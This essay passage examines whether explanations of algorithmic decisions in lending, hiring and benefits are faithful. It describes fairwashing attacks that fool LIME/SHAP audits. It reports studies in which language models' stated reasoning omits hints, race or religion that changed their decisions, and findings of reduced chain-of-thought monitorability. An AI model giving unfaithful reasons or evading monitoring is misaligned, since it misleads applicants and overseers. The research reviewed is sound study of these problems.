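Somebody has to decide what counts as close and how many features to report. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model behaves very irregularly even near the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the result to the user. The variants are random, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME, warned users not to overlook uncertainty in the fitting process.

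### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations for the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

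Krishna and colleagues then tested six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One held the records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending in the Loomis case. When the methods explained a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

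Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. In 86% of the answers to a survey of about 25 people from universities and companies, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, argues that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output, divide the inputs in the same way and use the same baseline.

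*GRANITE*, another 2026 paper, shows that correlated inputs can make explanation methods disagree even about an input with a simple linear effect. Suppose people with higher incomes tend to have less debt. One method changes income alone. Another also lets debt change as it usually would, so it attributes part of debt's effect to income. Both can accurately describe the model, but the lender still has to choose which explanation to put in its letter.

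The reasons given for a score also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions. Attributions were mostly similar among models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person on the same record and truthfully give different reasons. Each would have met a duty to report the factors its own system used, but the applicant might wrongly conclude that one of the refusal letters was false.

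### Would a higher income have helped?

An applicant who reads that income contributed −8 points will probably conclude that earning more would help. That is correct for the invented formula: the applicant earns €200 less than average, so each extra €100 would add 4 points. With a more complicated model, the conclusion can be wrong.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

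Suppose someone uses an input's contribution to guess whether raising the input would raise the score. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models in which it would, and specificity the guaranteed rate for models in which it would not. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for moderately complex models, including ordinary neural networks,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

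Random guessing does equally well. For example, always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The underlying problem is that a contribution also depends on how the model scores people very different from the applicant. Two models can give income the same contribution even if a small rise in this applicant's income would raise one model's score and lower the other's, because the models also differ in how they score other people.

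The papers *The Explanation Game* (January 2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (April 2026) construct models in which SHAP assigns zero importance to an input that determines the prediction and some importance to inputs that have no influence on it. These extreme examples prove that the failure is possible, but not that it is common.

Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 cases per dataset, they nudged inputs up and down to see how each network responded, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the response. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but also failed in many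 cases. The study did not test the tree-based models that some lenders use, and its theorem does not cover linear models.

A lender can avoid the problem by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs could test ten inputs with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. That many runs is practical for a credit model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of an input to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop.

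### The smallest change that would have worked

Counterfactual explanations also come from trying out changed inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered record $x'$ that is closest to the person's real record $x$ and produces a chosen output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

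The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for input $k$ and the median value. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This measure also tends to alter only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

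The loan applicant needs 30 more points. Earning €750 more a month or cutting debt by 15 percentage points would provide them. Removing the missed payment would add 40. If the typical deviation is €500 for income and 6 percentage points for debt, the distances are 1.5 for income and 2.5 for debt, so the program would suggest earning more. If the typical deviation for debt were 12 points, its distance would fall to 1.25 and the program would suggest paying off debt instead.

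If applicants have 0.2 missed payments on average, at least four in five have none, so the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero. The lender has to choose another scale for missed payments, and this technical choice can determine whether its letter mentions the false record.

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades to show how much the distance measure matters. For each student, they looked for changes in grades and exam score that would have produced an average prediction. One student, whose prediction was slightly above average, had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. A simple distance measure gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The weighted measure left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34.

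For Black students, the program also changed race to white in its counterfactuals, which revealed that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant.

### Who chooses the advice?

The lender usually decides which change to mention. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the lender cannot know which change is easiest for a particular person. One applicant may be about to get a raise, while another could sell a car and clear a debt. To find out, the lender would have to ask applicants about their health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy.

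An action can also change more than one input. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment to zero, and a model that uses both inputs might still reject them.

The lender may also have its own interests. Barocas and colleagues note that it could tell an applicant what change would qualify them for an expensive loan without mentioning what a cheaper one would require.

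Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals so that people can choose between them. This seems better for applicants, but it reveals more of the model. An applicant who knows the score, the cutoff and the two options of €750 or 15 percentage points can calculate the weights on income and debt exactly.

### Advice that expires

Advice can stop working because people follow it. Suppose many refused applicants cut their recorded debt to 15% of income by borrowing from relatives instead. This improves their files but not their finances, so low debt becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay. When the lender retrains its model, the penalty for each percentage point of debt falls from 2 points to 1. The starting value drops from 300 to 275, so that someone with the old average figures still scores 370. The applicant who followed the letter exactly now scores 275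 + 120 − 40 − 15 = 340, and the lender refuses again.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, a June 2025 paper, defines the condition that advice to an applicant would need to meet. If following the advice would have led to a favorable decision under the old model, it must also do so under the updated one, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

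*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, from July 2026, explains why ordinary methods do not ensure this. These methods look for changes that improve the prediction, whether or not they make the person more likely to repay. The paper proposes designing the model and the advice together, and finds that advice that improves real outcomes reduces gaming and makes predictions more accurate. But the lender needs to know what causes people to repay, which is much harder to learn than what predicts it.

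A legal solution would be simpler. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would move the risk of a changed model from the applicant to the lender, and give the lender good reason to avoid advice that is easy to game. An expiry date on the promise would limit the lender's costs.

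### Explanations that hide the reason

An operator can also mislead people deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a May 2026 review, describes a 2020 attack that exploits the artificial variants used by LIME and SHAP. These variants often look unlike real people, so a dishonest lender can add a detector that recognises them and sends them to a harmless second model, while a discriminatory model judges real applicants. In the demonstration, both methods consistently made the system look fair.

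A cruder trick requires no second model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, published in May 2025, considers a vendor that wants to use race without an auditor noticing. The vendor prepares the data before handing it over, and can lower the importance SHAP assigns to race by changing how race is represented. Such changes include replacing exact values with broad bands. The auditor sees the real model and correctly calculated contributions, but gets a false impression.

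The review also cites a 2022 proof that someone can make an unfair model look fair even when everyone can see its decisions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards. An auditor should therefore inspect the model in use and, as Krishnan suggests, compare its decisions across groups.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding these problems by using models that people can understand directly. Rudin argues that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and can cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 guide, makes the same case and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

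*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, supports part of this argument. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so nothing guarantees that a later explanation will match what the model does. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation is itself the explanation.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a weakness of traditional credit scorecards, which rate each input separately, by how common its value is among people who default. Using 85% of available credit therefore gets the same rating in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments.

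Newer readable models can take such combinations into account. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, a 2024 paper, limited each decision tree to two levels, so each tree could combine at most a few inputs. The resulting models could predict better than explainable boosting machines, a leading type of readable model.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting numerical quantities, such as prices. Readability came with some loss of accuracy, and methods that aim for very simple models also took much longer to train. The extra training time seems minor for a lender that retrains its model a few times a year.

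A harder objection is that supposedly readable models often aren't. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of important inputs. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) similarly argues that when models show the joint effect of two inputs as a contour map, the map is often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative allows only simple, smooth shapes. On six datasets, it was as accurate as standard models that treat each input separately, and nearly as accurate as models with the irregular maps. Its accuracy still depended on how many shapes a person had to inspect.

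These results add to Buijsman's evidence that a readable model is worth trying first, but they are less relevant to scans and other images, where a single input is just a pixel.

Even when a model is readable, the lender still chooses which reasons to report. The invented formula is easy to read, yet changing the comparison group removed the missed payment from the letter. The lender can avoid this by listing all three inputs with the values on file, but if a model has hundreds of inputs, the lender has to leave most of them out.

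## Can an operator explain a decision made with a language model?

Credit models take a fixed list of inputs, such as income and debt. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes free text and generates more text. An employer can give it sixty CVs and ask for a ranking, and a benefits agency can give it a claimant's file and ask for a draft decision. A job title, a hobby or the tone of a cover letter could affect the result, so the operator has no short list of inputs to report. The model will also write a fluent reason for any result on request. But the law requires the reasons that actually produced the decision, and the model's stated reason may not be one of them.

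### The same file, a different answer

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. An operator can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the output may still vary. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, attribute this variation to small numerical effects and to the way providers group requests for processing. One different word early in a text can change everything after it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) describes five runs, all at temperature zero, of a tool that finds personal details in medical notes. The share of flagged passages that were personal details ranged from 83.6% to 93.5%.

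Borderline applicants are probably the most likely to get different recommendations from different runs. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a word's probability hardly varies between runs when it is close to 0 or 1, but varies significantly when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model recommends interviewing a candidate in 60% of runs, two runs on the same CV will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a reason that fits one run's recommendation may contradict the other's.

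The provider may also update the model, so the operator has to record which version made each decision, as it would with a credit score.

### Reasons written after the answer, and before it

Suppose a candidate ranked fortieth asks why, and the recruiter passes the question to the model. The model generates a plausible reply from the CV, the ranking and the question, but this reply may not match the calculation that produced the ranking.

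Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and then answer. This seems more promising, because text that comes before the answer can influence it. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can still mislead:

- The model has in effect settled on an answer from the prompt, and the reasoning only justifies it.
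- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words do not describe that computation.
- The exact choice or order of words carries information that a human reader cannot see.

The first problem seems the most likely in hiring. A model may need to write out its steps to do a hard calculation, but it can reject a CV without doing so and still give a plausible reason. The operator may not even see the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reason to withhold it, because competitors could use it to train their own models.

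### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, introduced a way to catch unfaithful reasoning. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
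2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) had run this test on two leading models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested twelve models with public weights and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates varied little with model size but greatly with the type of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints about an answer the model had supposedly given before. This is a concern for benefits decisions, because a file that records an earlier refusal resembles a hint about an earlier answer.

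These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure, and an update to the model by the service that supplied it. An operator that rents a model may also be unsure which version it is using.

The visible answer discloses much less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the same twelve models and found that in 55.4% of 10,506 hint-influenced cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. An employer that pastes the visible answer into a rejection letter would therefore often leave out an influence that appears in the model's reasoning.

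Disclosure also depends on where the information comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave fifteen models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as one that looks up emails or notes. When the answers followed the preference, every model was less likely to say in its reasoning that it was doing so if the text had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them, sometimes by reducing disclosure when the preference was in the user's message. Benefits systems that fetch documents from a case file work in much the same way, although the experiment did not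 test them.

### The same CV with another name

A more direct test for high-stakes decisions is to change a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and nothing else. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this with CVs. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests. But with realistic details added, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Changing the candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and neither appeared in its reasoning for any of them.

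*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to loans and university admissions and automated the search for hidden influences. One model suggested attributes that might affect decisions, and the program then added or removed each attribute in hundreds or thousands of applications. An attribute counted as a hidden influence if it significantly shifted decisions but the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

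Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant but outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. The refused applicant would have received a letter about debt with correct figures, and could not have discovered the real difference without seeing the other file.

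Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 points. Models differed in how much they disclosed, and Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed applicants' likely ethnicity openly, sometimes to call it irrelevant. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern across 29 models and 177 occupations, with an advantage for female and Black candidates and a disadvantage for disabled candidates.

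Such tests can also produce false alarms. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined 41,717 comparisons in which a model had to choose between two CVs. The model appeared to select one group at 39% of the other's rate, but the format and order of the CVs caused the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided order effects by having the model judge each application separately.

Hobbies, languages and volunteering can reveal a candidate's background, so removing names from CVs does not reliably prevent bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen models on anonymised CVs and found that asking for explanations may even amplify bias.

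### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot report everything that happens inside a model, so failing to mention the hint does not prove that the stated steps were irrelevant. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases labelled unfaithful. For one small model, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples of its reasoning would mention the professor's hint was close to 90%. But extra samples barely raised this chance when the hint was in the question's metadata.

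This is a good defence of reading a model's reasoning for clues, but it helps a refused applicant much less, because a letter that leaves out the main reason is inadequate even if everything in it is true.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what explanations add. Five other models tried to predict how a model would judge a slightly different case, such as an older patient, first without its explanation of the original case and then with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the gain is

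$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, so they contain real information. But 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. An operator sending 10,000 letters could not accept that rate, especially since it would not know which letters were misleading.

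More capable models have not solved the problem. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remains readable. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less of it in more powerful models. These findings mainly concern dangerous behaviour and don't include an error rate for rejection letters. OpenAI also says its results come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

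### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal calculations instead of its words. Karvonen and Marks used them to find one pattern of internal activity that differed between Black and white candidates and another that differed between men and women. They shifted both patterns to a neutral midpoint while the model was judging CVs. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and was always below 2.5. This is strong evidence that the patterns had influenced decisions in general.

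Explaining one rejection this way is much harder. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found internal signals for many job-related attributes that affected hiring answers, but the strength of these signals differed very little between "yes" and "no" decisions. Measuring them for one candidate would therefore do little to explain that candidate's rejection. An employer could run the file again with the race signal neutralised and see whether the result changed, but this tests only one suspected cause. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model generally lack.

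### Let a published rule decide

An operator can avoid much of the problem by giving the model a smaller job. Suppose a benefit is available to people with savings below €10,000. The language model extracts the balance from the bank statements, and an ordinary program applies the limit. The agency can then truthfully write, "We recorded savings of €12,000, and the limit is €10,000," and the claimant can check both numbers.

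Mandl and colleagues propose a similar structure for software development. The model's work remains provisional until a fixed check accepts it, and two outputs $y$ and $y'$ count as equivalent if

$$\pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

where $\pi$ picks out only the properties that the next step uses. Two runs may summarise a bank statement in different words, but the claimant gets the same decision if both extract the same balance.

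The model can still extract the wrong number, for instance by counting a relative's share of a joint account, so the letter should name the statement and account the number came from. The design also fails when a rule depends on judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job. If the model supplies "no good reason" as a fact, the program applies the rule correctly, but the judgement that needs explaining was still made inside the model. A rule may also be unfair even if everyone can read it, as Robodebt showed.

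### Tie each reason to a document

For questions of judgement, the agency can require the model to quote a passage from the file for every reason it gives. A program can check that the passage is in the file, and a caseworker can check that it supports the reason. The decision letter might then say, "Your employer's letter of 3 March states that you resigned without notice." If the caseworker weighs the evidence and adopts that reason, the agency can truthfully give it as a reason for the decision, but it cannot claim that the passage caused the model's recommendation.

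The main danger is that the model leaves out relevant evidence. It may quote the employer's letter and omit a doctor's note explaining the resignation, so the caseworker has to look for evidence for the other side. Models can also rely on an unreliable report, and a real quotation from it would pass the program's check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave almost as much weight to sources with impossible statistics as to sources with valid ones, and that reasoning before answering did not correct this.

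### Run the decision again

The third design is based on counterfactual explanation. Suppose an employer thinks a two-year gap in a CV caused a low ranking. Using the same model version and instructions, the employer runs the original CV fifty times and a version without the gap fifty times. If the model recommends an interview in 5 runs with the gap and 40 without it, the employer can truthfully say that removing the gap greatly improved the candidate's chances. A single run without the gap would be weak evidence, because the model's answer can change even when the CV stays the same.

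This works only for changes that somebody thinks to test, and it is difficult to change one thing in free text without changing others. To remove the gap from the CV, the employer must invent two years of work, which may also add experience. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed attributes in a quality check because the edits changed too much else. In a ranking, the result also depends on the other fifty-nine CVs and possibly their order, so the employer has to keep all sixty CVs and test them in different orders too.

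Even a clean result needs interpretation, because two groups can get different scores for different reasons. *PopResume* (2026) separates the effect of a protected attribute that runs through qualifications and experience from the effect that runs through stand-ins such as names and addresses. Either effect can produce a gap, but only the second points directly to the use of a stand-in for race or sex.

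Re-running is therefore better for checking a proposed reason than for finding one. An employer that needs to give every rejected candidate a reliable reason could have the model extract qualifications and years of experience, publish how many points each is worth, and have a program add them up. The employer would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive, but each candidate could see where they lost points.

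## Does an explanation help a person challenge a wrong decision?

An explanation may show a candidate where they lost points, but the candidate may still have to show that the deduction was wrong. Most technical research on explanations concerns recourse, which assumes that the decision was right. Freiesleben and colleagues instead assume that the decision was wrong and ask what evidence should make an organisation reverse it by its own standards. For a loan application, let $\hat{d}$ be the lender's actual decision. The epistemically correct decision, $d$, is the one that the applicant's true features and the lender's threshold warrant. The normatively correct decision, $d^*$, is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay.

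An applicant has epistemic grounds to contest a refusal if $\hat{d} \neq d$, and normative grounds if $\hat{d} \neq d^*$. Two weaker levels concern errors about similar people, real or imaginary:

| Level, strongest first | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person would do | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what the person's true features warrant | The lender refuses someone whose true features score 360 |
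| Somewhere contestability | The lender would decide wrongly about someone similar | The lender would wrongly approve an applicant who earns slightly more |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | The model puts a similar applicant's chance of repaying at 80% instead of 60%, though the lender would rightly approve both |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods reveal errors only at the two lower levels. Such an error gives the lender little reason to reverse this applicant's refusal, because almost every model is wrong about some people.

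### Why a strange explanation proves so little

In 2018 Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing behaviour that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a large decision tree they trained on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The refused applicant who came closest to approval had asked for 1,344, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, also showed that asking for more money helped.

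This seems wrong because a tiny change reversed the decision, and because a bigger loan should be harder to get. The tree was indeed poor, as it was right in 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But the applicant still cannot tell whether the tree should have approved the loan of 1,344 or should also refuse one of 1,382.

The refusal can be the correct decision. In an example adapted from the paper, a lender requires a better than 50% chance of repayment. One applicant's true chance is 20%, and a very similar applicant's is 26%. The model doubles both figures, so the lender refuses the first at 40% and approves the second at 52%. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the inconsistency, but the lender's mistake was to approve the second applicant.

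LIME can mislead people in a similar way. Suppose the same model estimates an 80% chance for someone whose true chance is 60%, and a 70% chance for someone whose true chance is 65%. Its estimate is lower for the second person when it should be higher, yet both people rightly get their loans.

Anchors, a method from the creators of LIME, looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases. A customer might learn that the model refuses almost everyone who has a certain type of current account and wants a loan for more than 31 months. If the customer is right that good savings are reason enough to approve such a loan, the model must be wrong about some people who meet both conditions, though not necessarily about this customer.

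All of this assumes that common sense is right, and it often isn't. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can sign the contract. A very high income can also come from irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less likely.

The invented lender's formula fits common sense. Higher income raises the score, debt lowers it, and similar applicants get similar scores. The refused applicant would therefore not find the false record by looking for something in the formula that defies common sense.

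### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One comes from the arbitrary choices in training a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. A lender that repeats the training with different choices will get models that are about equally accurate overall but produce different decisions for some applicants.

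Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 approve an applicant while 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

$$P(\hat{d} \neq d) \ge \min\{P(\hat{d} = 1),\; P(\hat{d} = 0)\}$$

where the probabilities refer to the random choice of model. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as grounds for contesting a decision, unless the lender has a good reason to think its own model is better than the others. They want lenders to tell applicants how far the models disagree. The lender should draw the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data, which would stop it from choosing only models that support its decision.

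However, disagreement between models should not be enough to force a reversal. The 30% is the risk the lender takes before it picks a model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If the applicant's true chance of repaying is far below the threshold, the refusal is correct and the 30 approving models are wrong. A rule that disagreement overturns decisions would also take loans away from approved applicants whose cases divided the models in the same way.

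The right response depends on how the models' estimates differ. If they all fall between 48% and 52% and the threshold is 50%, approving and refusing cost the lender about the same, so it could approve the applicant at little cost. If the estimates range from 20% to 80%, the lender knows very little about this applicant and should look for more evidence before deciding.

Comparing models would not help the applicant whose record falsely lists a missed payment. The theorem assumes that the record is correct, and 100 models given the same false entry could all reject the application.

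### Correcting the record and running it again

In the loan case, incorrect feature values are the most useful evidence because the corrected record meets the lender's own approval threshold. This argument for reversal assumes that the model itself is right, but the lender can hardly deny that without casting doubt on all its other decisions.

The data behind a decision may be wrong. Someone may have changed jobs since the lender recorded their employment, a credit history may list the same debt twice, or a court judgment may concern another person with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data and to have "what-if access", meaning they can run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs of their choice.

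The result of the second run matters because not every error changes the decision. On this account, Sayers had no grounds for a reversal, since GMAC would have refused her anyway because of her real debts.

### Facts that the model never received

Sometimes the record is correct but leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence", and give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history. In the loan case, suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because their employer paid everyone's wages a week late. The formula counts missed payments and has no input for the reason.

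The philosophical basis for accepting such evidence is the principle of total evidence, the idea that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that an ideal model with more kinds of information makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than one with fewer.

Applicants send real lenders only the facts that help them, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone. It also assumes that the lender knows exactly how much weight to give this information, but no model has learned what a late wage payment means for repayment. Someone at the lender has to judge that, and the applicant has to persuade them. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often becomes a negotiation. They think overruling evidence matters most when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person, so wide disagreement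 among models would be a good reason to invite it.

They also argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all this evidence when a decision is fully automated. The right to express one's point of view would cover additional facts, and the right to an explanation could cover what-if access and disagreement among models. The argument for what-if access seems fairly strong, because the EU Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. A right to learn about disagreement among models looks less secure, at least in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice ruled that people cannot use the right to an explanation to demand proof that a scoring model is sound.

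### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal?

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability, which they define as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a request for a review, a correction or a new run as such a demand. They adopt a triggering standard, under which the organisation must investigate if the evidence shows a serious possibility of error. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, under which the evidence must be enough to change the result.

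Disagreement among models seems to be enough to trigger a review but not to overturn a decision. A corrected record that scores 360 is enough for both. A strange explanation might justify a review if it reveals something serious, but Freiesleben and colleagues are right that it cannot settle the case.

Huang and Grote then ask which errors a counterfactual explanation would reveal. Such an explanation can be powerful evidence of discrimination. If an employer's model would have selected a rejected candidate had he been white, that fact alone may be enough to contest the rejection. But the employer could truthfully tell him instead that one more year of experience would have been enough to get him the job. Programs that search for useful advice on getting a different decision normally ignore race and age because people cannot change them, so they leave out the characteristics that matter most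 in a discrimination complaint.

Testing for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Challenging other errors requires knowledge that the person may not have. Huang and Grote imagine a man named Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as high-risk for chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. A counterfactual explanation that mentioned his diet could help him show that the pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knew how diet, iron and fatigue are linked.

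Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her the ratio she needed, because hers is already below it. But the bank might instead tell her how much more she should save, which wouldn't reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her whether her record is correct.

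### Letting people test the model themselves

Huang and Grote's remedy resembles what-if access. They would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Someone who suspects discrimination could change the race in their data, while someone who suspects an outdated record could change the income. The organisation would no longer choose which counterfactuals people see, so it could not pick only harmless ones.

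People may still not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it could affect his results. Huang and Grote therefore also propose case workers who know the law, the field and the model. These case workers could ask about things the person had not thought to mention, as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about their habits. Huang and Grote also suggest publishing which features generally matter most, to help people decide where to look.

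One objection to such access is that a competitor could use the answers to copy the model. This risk depends on what the answers contain. If the invented lender returned a score for every query, the refused applicant could change income, missed payments and debt one at a time and work out the whole formula from three answers. If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", the applicant could still check whether they would have been approved without the missed payment, and the answer would reveal very little about the model. Freiesleben and colleagues define what-if access as access to the model's estimates, but a yes or no would often be enough for a challenge. It would be less helpful to an applicant who needed to show that race had lowered their score without changing the decision.

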